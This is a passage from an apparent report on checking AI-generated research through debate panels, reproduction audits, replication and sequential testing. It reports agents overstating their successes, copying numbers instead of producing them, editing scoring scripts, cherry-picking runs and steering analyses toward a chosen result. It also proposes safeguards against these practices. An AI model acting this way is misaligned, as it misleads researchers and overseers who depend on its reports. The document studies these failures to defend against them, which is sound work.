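Before the experiment, three agents argue about what to test. The Innovator proposes risky hypotheses, the Pragmatist asks whether the available computers and time are enough, and the Contrarian looks for weaknesses and other explanations. A fourth agent, the synthesizer, turns the discussion into two to four hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong and lists the baselines each one needs.

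After the experiment, a new panel discusses the results. The Optimist points out strong findings, the Skeptic questions their statistical significance, and the Methodologist checks whether others could reproduce them and whether test data leaked into training. The synthesizer then separates supported claims from unsupported ones before any writing starts, and the system decides whether to proceed, refine the experiment or return to the hypotheses. The roles can change to suit the field. In particle physics, a Theorist, a Phenomenologist and an Experimentalist discuss the hypotheses.

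The panels are used because a model that proposes a hypothesis has no incentive to disprove it. Assigned roles only partly address this. The Contrarian is instructed to object, but the synthesizer merges its objections with the other agents' views instead of ruling for one side.

#### Removing the debates

Liu and colleagues removed the debates from the system and tested it on ten machine-learning topics. For each version, they ran every topic three times without human help and kept the best paper. Papers received a quality score from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 5 counted as acceptance.

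| Version | Average quality | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.62 | 3 of 10 |
| Without debates | 4.25 | 1 of 10 |
| Without the check on reported numbers | 5.48 | 5 of 10 |

Removing the debates lowered the score by 1.37 points, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.003) and a larger one than removing any other single component caused. But the test removed both panels at once, so it can't show which one helped. It also didn't compare the panels with a single agent that used the same amount of computing to criticise its own work.

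The last row of the table shows a bigger problem with the quality score. Normally, the system rejects a paper if a number in its main sections doesn't match the experiment records. Without that check, more papers passed, but three of the five accepted papers contained values that appeared in no record. The average score hardly fell despite these invented numbers, so it can't show that debate reduces false claims, even if it shows that debate improves papers in other ways.

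One of the case studies also shows the panels missing a serious fault. The topic was cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data by testing it on data held back from training. In the fully automatic run, all eight methods gave identical results with zero bias, so the paper had nothing to compare. The numbers were real and passed the check on reported numbers. The system finished the manuscript even though the panels were part of this run.

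A second run avoided the fault because a person told the system to check whether the methods gave different results. In a separate test on the same ten topics, human guidance at six decision points raised average quality from 4.03 to 7.27, counting only runs that produced a valid paper.

### Debate, its design and how researchers measure it

*BadScientist* did not test debate, and the flawed-paper experiment tested only one system in which agents discuss the paper. Both mainly show how weak a single reviewer can be. That is a reason to try adding a critic, but the critic would be a similar model and might miss the same errors. If it doesn't detect that a conclusion goes beyond the results, it can't point this out to the judge. As in the experiments with known answers, a critic probably helps only if it is better than the judge at finding errors.

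In *BadScientist*, reviewers voiced concerns that were then ignored. This is a different kind of failure, and debate might address it more directly, because a judge who has to rule on a specific objection can't simply average it with other considerations. The ruling would help only if the judge checked the objection, since the reviewers also raised doubts about many real papers.

The two experiments that compared systems with and without debate had conflicting results. This may be partly because their purposes differ. An objection is probably more useful before an experiment than after publication, when the author can only rewrite the text. The way quality was measured may also contribute. The quality scores for AutoResearchClaw appear to come from an AI judge, and when Havranek and Irsova tried AI judges, one of them reversed the authors' preference. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026),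 which uses discussion to review papers within automated research, also notes that its benefits depend heavily on how the agents interact.

These results are at most weak evidence for or against judged debate for checking papers, because none of the experiments had a judge hear both sides and then rule on whether a paper's claim was correct. A direct test would be fairly easy to set up, since Dycke and Gurevych have released their flawed and harmless versions of papers. A critic could attack each version, a proposer could defend it, and a judge could rule. Researchers would then compare the verdicts with those of a judge who read only the paper, and of one who read a single critique produced with as much compute as the whole debate. The results would show how often the judge accepts flawed versions, and whether the critic wins even against harmless ones by objecting to everything.

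## Rerunning the work behind a claim

Reproduction means rerunning an analysis with the same data and code. If two debaters disagree about whether an experiment produced a particular number, a judge can have someone rerun the experiment, and the result won't depend on which debater is more persuasive.

### The procedure

1. The organiser picks the results to check and sets a tolerance for each, before anyone runs anything.
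2. The organiser collects the code, data, random seeds and logs.
3. Someone other than the author installs the software in a clean environment, meaning a computer that holds only what the author released. On the author's own machine, a leftover file could hide the fact that a step is missing.
4. That person or agent runs the experiments, saves all the output and compares each result with the reported one.
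5. The organiser classifies every mismatch by its cause.

The tolerance matters because many results vary by chance. Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across training runs. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5, or about 0.7 points, so a tolerance of 1.4 points passes about 95% of honestly reported scores. But if the paper claims a one-point improvement over the baseline, a single rerun within that tolerance can't confirm it.

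An example in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) shows why the last step is needed. A paper reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, with a tolerance of 0.001, but the code produces 0.64 and 0.36. These are the squares of the reported values, so the code evidently omits a square root. The author corrects the code, and a second run resolves the discrepancy.

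Mismatches have several other causes:

| What happens in the rerun | What the judge can conclude |
|---|---|
| The code crashes or a file is missing | Nothing yet about the claim |
| Only a reduced version is affordable | The full result remains unverified |
| The number changes with the random seed | The result is unstable, or the author reported a lucky run |
| The code does something the paper doesn't describe | The paper or the code is wrong |
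| The number matches, but the script only read it from a saved file | Nobody has rerun the experiment |

Dong and colleagues used an AI agent to check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers before a conference published them. Each paper's authors first stated which command produced each result, how closely a rerun should match and what outsiders could not reproduce. Of the 85 checks that did not succeed, 68 required nothing from the author, often because the author had already disclosed the obstacle. Three of the 48 successful checks still required a clarification or repair. Human reviewers approved 20 requests and eventually closed all of them, though some results remained only partly verified.

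### What a rerun catches and what it repeats

A rerun can expose work that never happened, because no script produces the result, and code that differs from the described method. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI system inspect 100 papers from NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. The system found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers that came with code, mostly missing code and mismatches with the paper. Only 8 papers had code the system could locate for every traced result. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect. So mismatches between code and paper are common in conference papers as well as in agents' papers.

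Rerunning an analysis with a different seed, or with one minor choice changed, can show that its conclusion is unstable. A reader can't see this if the paper reports a single run.

However, rerunning a study with a flawed design gives the same wrong answer. In the invented pneumonia study, a rerun would use the same hand-picked control group and again show a two-day benefit. A rerun also repeats any bug in the code. New code written from the paper's description is unlikely to contain the same bug. In *Read Paper, Write Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote such code for social-science papers. When the new code gives a different result, someone has to find out whether the old code, the new code or the description is wrong.

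### The ICML 2026 audits

In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, had AI agents audit all 168 papers that the machine-learning conference ICML had selected for oral presentation. These were the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. The agents downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper.

*OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in 8 of them. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The denominator makes little difference, since 8 papers are 7.6% of 105 and 8.7% of 92. 程 overstates the result by calling the other 58 of the 92 impossible to reproduce,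 since the agents may have reproduced up to 40% of the claims in each.

The median paper scored 28% to 30%, depending on how many checkable claims a paper needed to be included. These figures don't mean that most of the claims are false. When SAI left out experiments that the agents had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. Some of the remaining failures came from missing files, incomplete instructions and broken software dependencies. Four papers relied on AI models that are no longer online, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

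Other findings count more directly against a paper. One paper's main claim was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%, about eight times as high. Unless the researchers released a different version from the one they tested, the claim is false. Another paper reported a table of scores from an AI judge, but its code contained neither the judge nor any script that could compute the scores. The scores are therefore unsupported, though they may be correct.

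Cost is also an obstacle. SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper, more than $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers, and almost $2.2 million for the most expensive.

A second audit ran from July 15 to August 2. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the research site AlphaXiv invited volunteers to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 of them, or 12%. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was contested or appeared false.

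Many of these tests were probably small. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit, a tiny fraction of what SAI's median rerun would cost. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. This can happen even if neither team made a mistake, for example if one tests a method at an extreme setting and the other at a typical one.

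The auditors made mistakes too. The organisers rechecked every claim that a participant said was false and withdrew one verdict because the auditing agent had compared running times in different units. Without the recheck, this error would have led to a public accusation against a correct paper.

Discrepancies are also common outside machine learning. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) ran an AI workflow on the published data and code of 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy in an appendix table does not necessarily affect an article's conclusion, so this count, like SAI's, is not an error rate.

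### How well agents reproduce research

An agent may fail to reproduce a result because the result is wrong or because the agent isn't good enough. Benchmarks try to measure how well agents can reproduce results. This is now easy for agents when the released code is known to work, and recent models have nearly reached the maximum score on CORE-Bench, which tests this case. Rebuilding a method without the code is much harder. In 2025, the best agent in *PaperBench* scored 21.0% on rebuilding the methods of 20 ICML papers, though the models tested are long out of date.

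*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) set a harder test. It chose one result to reproduce from each of 100 NeurIPS papers and fixed a tolerance and a computing budget. Four agents each tried every paper once. A separate AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, then traced which run had produced each number the agents reported.

| What the researchers released | What the agent had to do | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
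|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% |
| Data only | Write the method from the paper | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the strongest agents might do much better. Training for the task also helps. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small model, Faraday, that beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating papers it had not seen in training.

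More computing time would probably not have helped the four agents much, since their failed attempts used on average only 29% of what was available. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the method and never check any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. No human had tried to reproduce the papers on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't say whether the agent, chance or the paper was responsible.

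The agents' own reports were unreliable, sometimes overstating their successes and sometimes understating them. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, while the grader confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, and the grader found 27. In nine attempts, the main fault was that the agent had repeated a number from the released files instead of producing its own.

With success rates this low, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose an agent reproduces 41% of correct results and, through copying or luck, 2% of wrong ones. A judge who was 70% sure of a result should be 98% sure after a success, and still 58% sure after a failure. If the agent could reproduce 95% of correct results, a failure would lower the judge's confidence to about 11%. Until agents improve, an organiser who treats every failure as a refutation will reject many sound papers.

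### When the author runs the test

A research agent usually tests its own claims, so it can corrupt the test, deliberately or not. A simple rerun often fails to reveal the corruption because it repeats the same test.

The agent might change the evaluation code. Suppose a program gets 80 of 100 test cases right, gets 10 wrong and crashes on 10, so its accuracy is 80%. If the agent edits the scoring script to skip crashes, the accuracy becomes 80 out of 90, or 89%, and every rerun of the edited script will reproduce that figure. Changes to a scoring script can also be legitimate. In one RECLAIM attempt, the original script needed more memory than the computer allowed, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote it and checked the new version against the old one. In another attempt, the model replaced a software package with a version it had not validated, and the grader disqualified the result.

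Test data can also leak into development. An agent that tries 50 settings and keeps the one with the best test score has partly fitted its method to those test cases. Some of the papers in the Into the Unknown benchmark had this fault.

The agent can also run a fair test many times and report only the best results. Agents did this in InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, by picking the best run for each dataset. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from the test.

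Choosing the best model separately for each dataset inflates the average score much more than choosing one model for all of them. Suppose an agent trains ten equally good models and tests them on nine datasets, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten such scores is about 1.5 points above average, so if the agent picks the best score on every dataset, its overall average is about 1.5 points too high. If it has to pick one model for all nine datasets, the chance variation partly cancels out, and the average is only about 1.5 / √9 = 0.5 points too high.

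Rerunning the selected models with their original seeds would reproduce the inflated scores. With new seeds, the scores would drop by the full 1.5 points on average, so an organiser who suspects selection should ask for new seeds.

### Taking the test out of the author's hands

The best protection against leaked test data is for an organiser to hold the test data. The agent submits a finished method, and the organiser scores it on data the agent has never seen. The organiser also has to limit the number of attempts, because an agent that sees the scores of 50 versions can still select the luckiest one.

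Tampering with the evaluation code is much harder if a separate executor runs the test with the original scoring script. The executor can be another AI agent, as long as the author can't edit the executor's files. Few research agents have had this kind of outside check. Ding and colleagues classed nine systems as completing the whole research loop by themselves, but found only one whose results an external test had validated during the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

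Selection is easiest to detect with logs of every run, including failed and discarded ones. The 936 agents that Maier describes kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Like the provenance checker, such a ledger helps catch misattributed numbers, but it doesn't show how many runs the agents left out. To show that, the computing system should record every run as it starts, in a log the agent can't edit. A judge who sees 200 runs in the log and one in the paper can then ask about the other 199.

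Even with all three protections, the test can miss errors in the data, because held-out data usually come from the same source as the rest. If a hospital's records often list the wrong drug, the held-out records do too, and a separate executor with complete logs will confirm the wrong result.

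## Testing a claim with new data and new experiments

Replication means testing the same claim again with new data or a new experiment. It can expose a false premise that both debaters and the judge accept, as Michelson and Morley's experiments did with the aether. For example, if a hospital's records often list the wrong drug, rerunning the analysis will not reveal the error. A new trial might, because its researchers would record for themselves which drug each patient received.

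### What makes a test informative

A good test of a claim has four stages:

1. Derive a prediction that would probably fail if the claim were false.
2. Fix the analysis, including what will count as a failure, before anyone sees the results.
3. Collect data that the claim's author has not seen.
4. Update the probability of the claim.

Bayes' rule tells the judge how far to update. For a claim H and a result E, its odds form is

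P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

In words, the odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

In the invented pneumonia study, the agent hand-picked the control group. Suppose a doctor gives the study's claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Researchers then randomly assign new patients to the drug or a placebo. Such a trial might succeed 90% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't, so a success has a likelihood ratio of 18. A success raises the doctor's odds to 18 to 4, a probability of about 82%, and a failure lowers the probability to about 3%.

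The agent could instead test the claim on another year of records from the same hospital. If these records have the same faults as the earlier ones, the claim might pass 95% of the time if the drug works and 80% of the time if it doesn't. Passing would then raise the probability that the drug works only from 20% to 23%, even though the data are new.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test like the randomised trial a severe test. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises the idea, a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have found a flaw if there were one. Mayo's account builds on Karl Popper's view that scientists should try to refute their claims.

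### Why the plan has to come first

Researchers preregister a study by recording its plan, usually in public, before they see the data. Without preregistration, even a well-designed test can lose its severity.

Suppose a drug has no effect and an agent tries 20 independent analyses. Each has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An agent that reports only its best analysis will therefore report a success 64% of the time, even though the drug is useless. The likelihood ratio of such a success can't be higher than 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6, however small the reported p-value is.

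In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) showed how easily agents can steer an analysis toward a chosen result. They gave two agents data from the same US health survey and opposite goals. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no association. Both had to use defensible methods, but they could choose whom to include and which other factors to adjust for.

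Both succeeded. The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre (p = 0.0006). The second found practically no difference (p = 0.855). These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's 95% confidence interval, in the same units, runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had shown only that its analysis couldn't detect such a tiny effect. Still, someone who read only one of the reports would get a very different impression from someone who read only the other.

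A plan should also state what the researchers will do with each possible result. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), a paper on AI agents that run software systems, describes a rule that the researchers set before any run. They would continue if two of three results were significant, release a limited version if the results were mixed, and change direction if there was no effect. Their system also stores the hypotheses an agent states while it works, and flags the case if the agent's final diagnosis differs from them. This makes it harder for an agent to present a late guess as its original prediction.

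An agent that runs thousands of tests can report mostly false findings even if it preregisters each one. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. If 100 of them are true, the tests detect 80% of those, and the significance threshold is 5%, the system reports 80 true findings and 95 false ones. The paper proposes software that prevents an agent from testing a hypothesis without updating a running statistical record, which is used to keep the share of false findings below a target. This correction fails if the agent's code trains a model on data reserved for testing, because the p-values it relies on are then too low.

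### Adding up evidence with POPPER

A single experiment rarely settles a claim, and researchers often choose the next one based on the last. Ordinary p-values are badly suited to this because someone who checks after every experiment and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has a new chance of accepting a false claim each time.

POPPER is a system of AI agents designed to avoid this problem. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe how it tests a claim such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a signalling protein of the immune system:

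1. A design agent proposes a smaller test. It sees only the names and descriptions of the available data, not the values.
2. Another AI model rejects the test if it has too little to do with the claim.
3. An execution agent writes the code, runs the test and reports a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier e-values.
5. It accepts the claim if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false acceptance. Otherwise it continues until it has used up its allowance of tests.

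An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no effect. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet that an effect exists, at odds that give the gambler no expected profit if it doesn't. Multiplying e-values corresponds to staking the whole payout from each bet on the next one.

Suppose α is 5%, so the threshold is 20, and three tests give e-values of 4, 0.8 and 7. The product is 4 after the first test. The second result counts slightly against the claim and lowers the product to 3.2. The third raises it to 4 × 0.8 × 7 = 22.4, which is above the threshold, so the system stops testing and accepts the claim.

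The threshold works because of Markov's inequality. If a number is never negative and averages at most 1, it can reach 20 at most one time in 20, since otherwise the average would be above 1. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that Ville's inequality extends this limit to the whole sequence. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often someone checks it.

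POPPER converts a p-value p to an e-value with the formula e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5 / √p. A p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of only 2.2, and a single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20. In exchange for this stricter requirement, testing can stop at any time.

In the ZAP70 example, the threshold was 10:

| What the test looked for | p-value | Product so far |
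|---|---|---|
| Physical contact between ZAP70's protein and others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ZAP70 being active in the same tissues as other genes of the pathway | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Variants that change ZAP70's activity also changing the pathway's activity | None reported | None reported |
| Rare variants of ZAP70 being associated with immune traits | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The final product implies that the third test counted as 0.5, the value for a test that finds nothing.

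#### When the guarantee holds

The limit on false acceptances depends on three conditions:

- **Relevance.** If the main claim is false, there must be no effect for any of the smaller tests to find.
- **Unseen data.** The agents must not choose a test after looking at its data, and must not have learned from those data in training.
- **Honest stopping.** The decision to stop may depend only on the results so far.

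Relevance is the hardest condition to ensure. ZAP70 could be active in the same tissues as the interleukin-2 genes because immune cells use all of these genes. The second test would then find a real correlation even if ZAP70 regulated nothing. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests and judged 77% relevant enough, while POPPER's own checker passed 85%. It is also doubtful that public databases meet the condition about training, because a language model has probably read papers that analysed them.

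Huang and colleagues measured false acceptances by shuffling the data to remove any real relationship. With α at 10%, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false claims and 58% to 64% of the true ones in three sets of tests. Without the relevance checker, false acceptances rose to 30% and 34% in the two sets about genes. Shuffling probably also removed many of the misleading correlations that real data contain, so the error rate on real claims could be higher.

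The agent's ability matters as much as the mathematics. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is long out of date. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, the false acceptance rate in one of the gene sets reached 78%. Agents failed most often because they misinterpreted a p-value (36% of failures) or designed a test badly (28%). Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians who tried the same task had error rates similar to POPPER's and took almost ten times as long, but nine people are too few to show that experts and POPPER are equally good.

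Later projects apply similar statistics to other problems. *E-valuator* (2025) uses sequential testing to improve the reliability of programs that check AI agents, and *Evidence-Gated Research* (2026) uses statistical control to decide when an automated search should adopt a new model.

As Fa and Culjak point out, POPPER has so far worked only with existing databases. Its "experiments" are new analyses of old measurements, so they share any fault in the original data collection. Huang and colleagues designed it to accept laboratory results too, but nobody had used it that way by April 2026.

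### Judging a plan before running it

New experiments are expensive, so it would help if AI models could reject bad plans before anyone runs them. In SoundnessBench, the test described earlier, AI models approved most of the unsound proposals, and strict instructions made them reject most of the sound ones too.

The labels came from conference reviewers who had read the full papers, including the results, so Ho and colleagues also asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the 1,099 proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the experiment didn't measure how often experts agree with one another, and it is unclear how much better a person would do than the models.

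Strict instructions mostly changed how readily a model approved proposals. Without them, GPT-5.4 was the best at rejecting unsound proposals, at 65%, but with them it rejected all 1,099 proposals. Claude Opus 4.6, however, became more accurate overall with strict instructions. An AI system that first searched the literature still approved 66% of unsound proposals, even at the most balanced of the settings tried.

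GPT-5.4 was better at catching obvious faults. When the researchers added a severe mismatch between hypothesis and experiment to 100 sound proposals, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. An organiser could reasonably use such a model to catch experiments that test the wrong thing, but not to decide which plans deserve funding. Newer models may do better.

### Choosing the next experiment

AI models are much better at deciding what to try next when they get quick, reliable feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model being tested described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

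They compared the models with the best attempt at each task by 24 human experts, who had the same budget and coding model. A model's compute multiplier is the amount of computing the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the amount the model needs to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, which don't account for how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

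The models were weaker at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to test claims, because without repeats a lucky run looks like a real improvement.

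More time to think may help. In one variant, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning while it waited for results. It often wrote down numerical predictions and criteria for abandoning an experiment in advance. This variant cost 53% more and was 1.38 times as efficient, but the difference in efficiency was not statistically significant.

TasteVal also gave the models a score that showed immediately whether an idea worked, which most scientists lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld this score on four of the tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that drop could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction. A high score on TasteVal also reflects skill at improving a method, which an agent can have without ever trying to prove itself wrong.

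### The A-Lab materials

The A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, mentioned earlier, shows how a real experiment can still be a weak test. Researchers give it a list of compounds that calculations predict to be stable, and its software proposes recipes for each. Robots mix and heat the powders, then measure the product by X-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on their arrangement, and the software uses this pattern to infer what the robots have made.

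In late 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. With some human help, the total rose to 43.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined all 43 claimed successes and concluded that none was new, because the software had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known. The most common problem was disorder. The calculations gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements often share positions. About two thirds of the 43 were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. X-ray diffraction can't always distinguish ordered from disordered versions, particularly if the elements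 scatter X-rays similarly.

Leeman and colleagues also criticised the logic of the test. Besides showing that the pattern fits the new compound, researchers have to check whether it fits known compounds, leftover ingredients or a mixture of them just as well. If it does, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the pattern is no evidence for a new material.

About two years after publication, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues revised the article in *Author Correction*. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, leaving 40 successes out of 57. They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and found four inconclusive, which reduced the final count to 36 of 57, or 63%. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The title now ends in "inorganic materials".

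Szymanski and colleagues don't accept all the criticism. In the correction, they maintain that the A-Lab identified the 36 compounds correctly, and independent reviewers assessed the new analysis. The two groups disagree partly because they define success differently. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, includes partially disordered versions of a target among the successes, but Leeman and colleagues would often call such a version a known material. So the claim that the robots usually made roughly the intended material has held up fairly well, but the claim that they discovered dozens of new materials has not.

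In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. A jammed rack or a spilled sample can still stop it until a student logs in, and people still have to verify the results.

### From cells to patients

AI systems have also proposed biological hypotheses that scientists then tested in the laboratory. In 2025, Robin, a system of AI agents built by the research organisation FutureHouse, suggested that the glaucoma drug ripasudil might treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed the drug because the disease might improve if certain cells in the retina became better at clearing away debris. When scientists tested the drug on such cells, the cells took up more material.

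That was a real test, because the drug could easily have had no effect. But it tested only the first part of the argument, since an experiment on cells in a dish can't show whether clearing more debris preserves anyone's sight.

Answering it takes years. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial on September 9, 2026. Phase 3 is normally the last stage before approval, which the lead investigator expects to take three to four years if things go well, according to the company's announcement.

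### What a test can leave open

#### Blaming an assumption

A prediction always depends on auxiliary assumptions as well as the claim being tested, for example that the chemicals were pure and the furnace was hot enough. When the prediction fails, a researcher can keep the claim and reject one of these assumptions instead.

The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its 57 targets, although calculations had predicted that nearly all of them were stable. Szymanski and colleagues blamed slow chemical reactions for 11 of the failures. If that was right, more grinding and heat should help. They tried this by hand and made two more targets, raising the success rate to 67%. They blamed errors in the calculations for three other failures. Excluding those three targets raises the rate to 70%.

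Both explanations may be correct, but only the first led to a new prediction that could have failed. Dropping failures from the total raises the success rate without adding evidence. A judge can reasonably accept an excuse for a failed prediction if it leads to another test, but should become more sceptical if excuses accumulate without new tests.

#### Faulty instruments

Repeating an experiment with the same faulty instrument usually repeats the error. More diffraction measurements would not have settled the dispute over disorder if diffraction couldn't distinguish the two arrangements. Leeman and colleagues recommend other techniques in such cases. As in the example of the ten studies, a replication with a different method is more useful than another run of the original experiment.

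#### Artificial data

Generative AI can produce realistic gene or protein measurements that nobody took. In *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, Burger (2026) argues that the risk depends on how researchers use the model's output. If they test a protein because of a nonsensical suggestion from the model, they waste some time and money. If they use the output in place of a measurement, made-up data can become part of the evidence.

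Burger considers some replacements fairly safe, such as using artificial control samples for comparison with real patients. Oddities the model invents would make the controls more varied, so researchers would be more likely to miss a real effect than to find a false one. This holds only if the artificial data are unbiased and varied enough. If the controls were too similar to one another, ordinary differences would look significant.

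Artificial data also can't add information that the original data lacked. Suppose researchers train a model on 20 real control patients and generate 2,000 artificial ones. A statistical test that counts these as real people will overstate the precision of the control average by a factor of ten (√(2,000 / 20) = 10). Any chance quirk in the original 20 could then look like an effect of the drug.

The hardest cases to notice may involve real data. In Öz (2026), *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, Burger told ScienceAlert that AI may distort genuine signals somewhere in the long computation that turns raw measurements into biological conclusions. An organiser can guard against this by keeping the raw measurements and repeating the main analysis without the generative step.

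#### Cost

Most AI-generated claims will never get a severe test, because proposing a claim takes far less work than testing it. In materials science, AI has identified millions of structures that should be stable, but laboratories had made only several hundred of them when the review *From prediction to realization* appeared. Someone has to choose which candidates to test, and the SoundnessBench results give little reason to leave that choice to an AI model alone.

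### Matching the wording to the evidence

A claim that has passed only some of these tests can still be useful if its wording doesn't go beyond the evidence. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) proposes that every claim come with a statement of a stronger claim that the evidence does not yet support. For example, a robotic laboratory could report that it made a target compound under stated conditions, and add that it has not shown the compound to be new.

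Applied to a drug, the idea gives a ladder of claims:

| Evidence | What a paper can say | What it can't say yet |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model's prediction | The drug is a candidate | The drug has an effect |
| A pattern in existing records | Patients who took the drug went home sooner | The drug was the reason |
| An experiment on cells | The drug changed these cells under these conditions | The drug helps patients |
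| One preregistered, randomised trial | The drug shortened stays in this trial | It will do so in other hospitals |
| Several independent trials with different patients | The drug shortens stays for patients like these | It works in the way the researchers think |

The difference in strength between one level of evidence and the next varies, and a study can be weaker than its level suggests. A doctor may learn less from a randomised trial in which half the patients drop out than from very good hospital records.

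Reports of AI discoveries often use wording that implies stronger evidence than they have. *Material Discovery Bench*, a test of AI models by the company Discovered Materials, has a column for "materials discovered", meaning materials that look stable in computer calculations. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged four per run. Only one of its materials had a plausible way to be made, and none from the other six models did. The company is trying to make the materials in its laboratory, but they remain candidates until it succeeds.

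## Combining the checks, and claims that cannot safely be tested

No single check catches every kind of error, so an organiser will usually want several. How much a second check adds depends mainly on whether it misses the same errors as the first.

### When two checks miss the same errors

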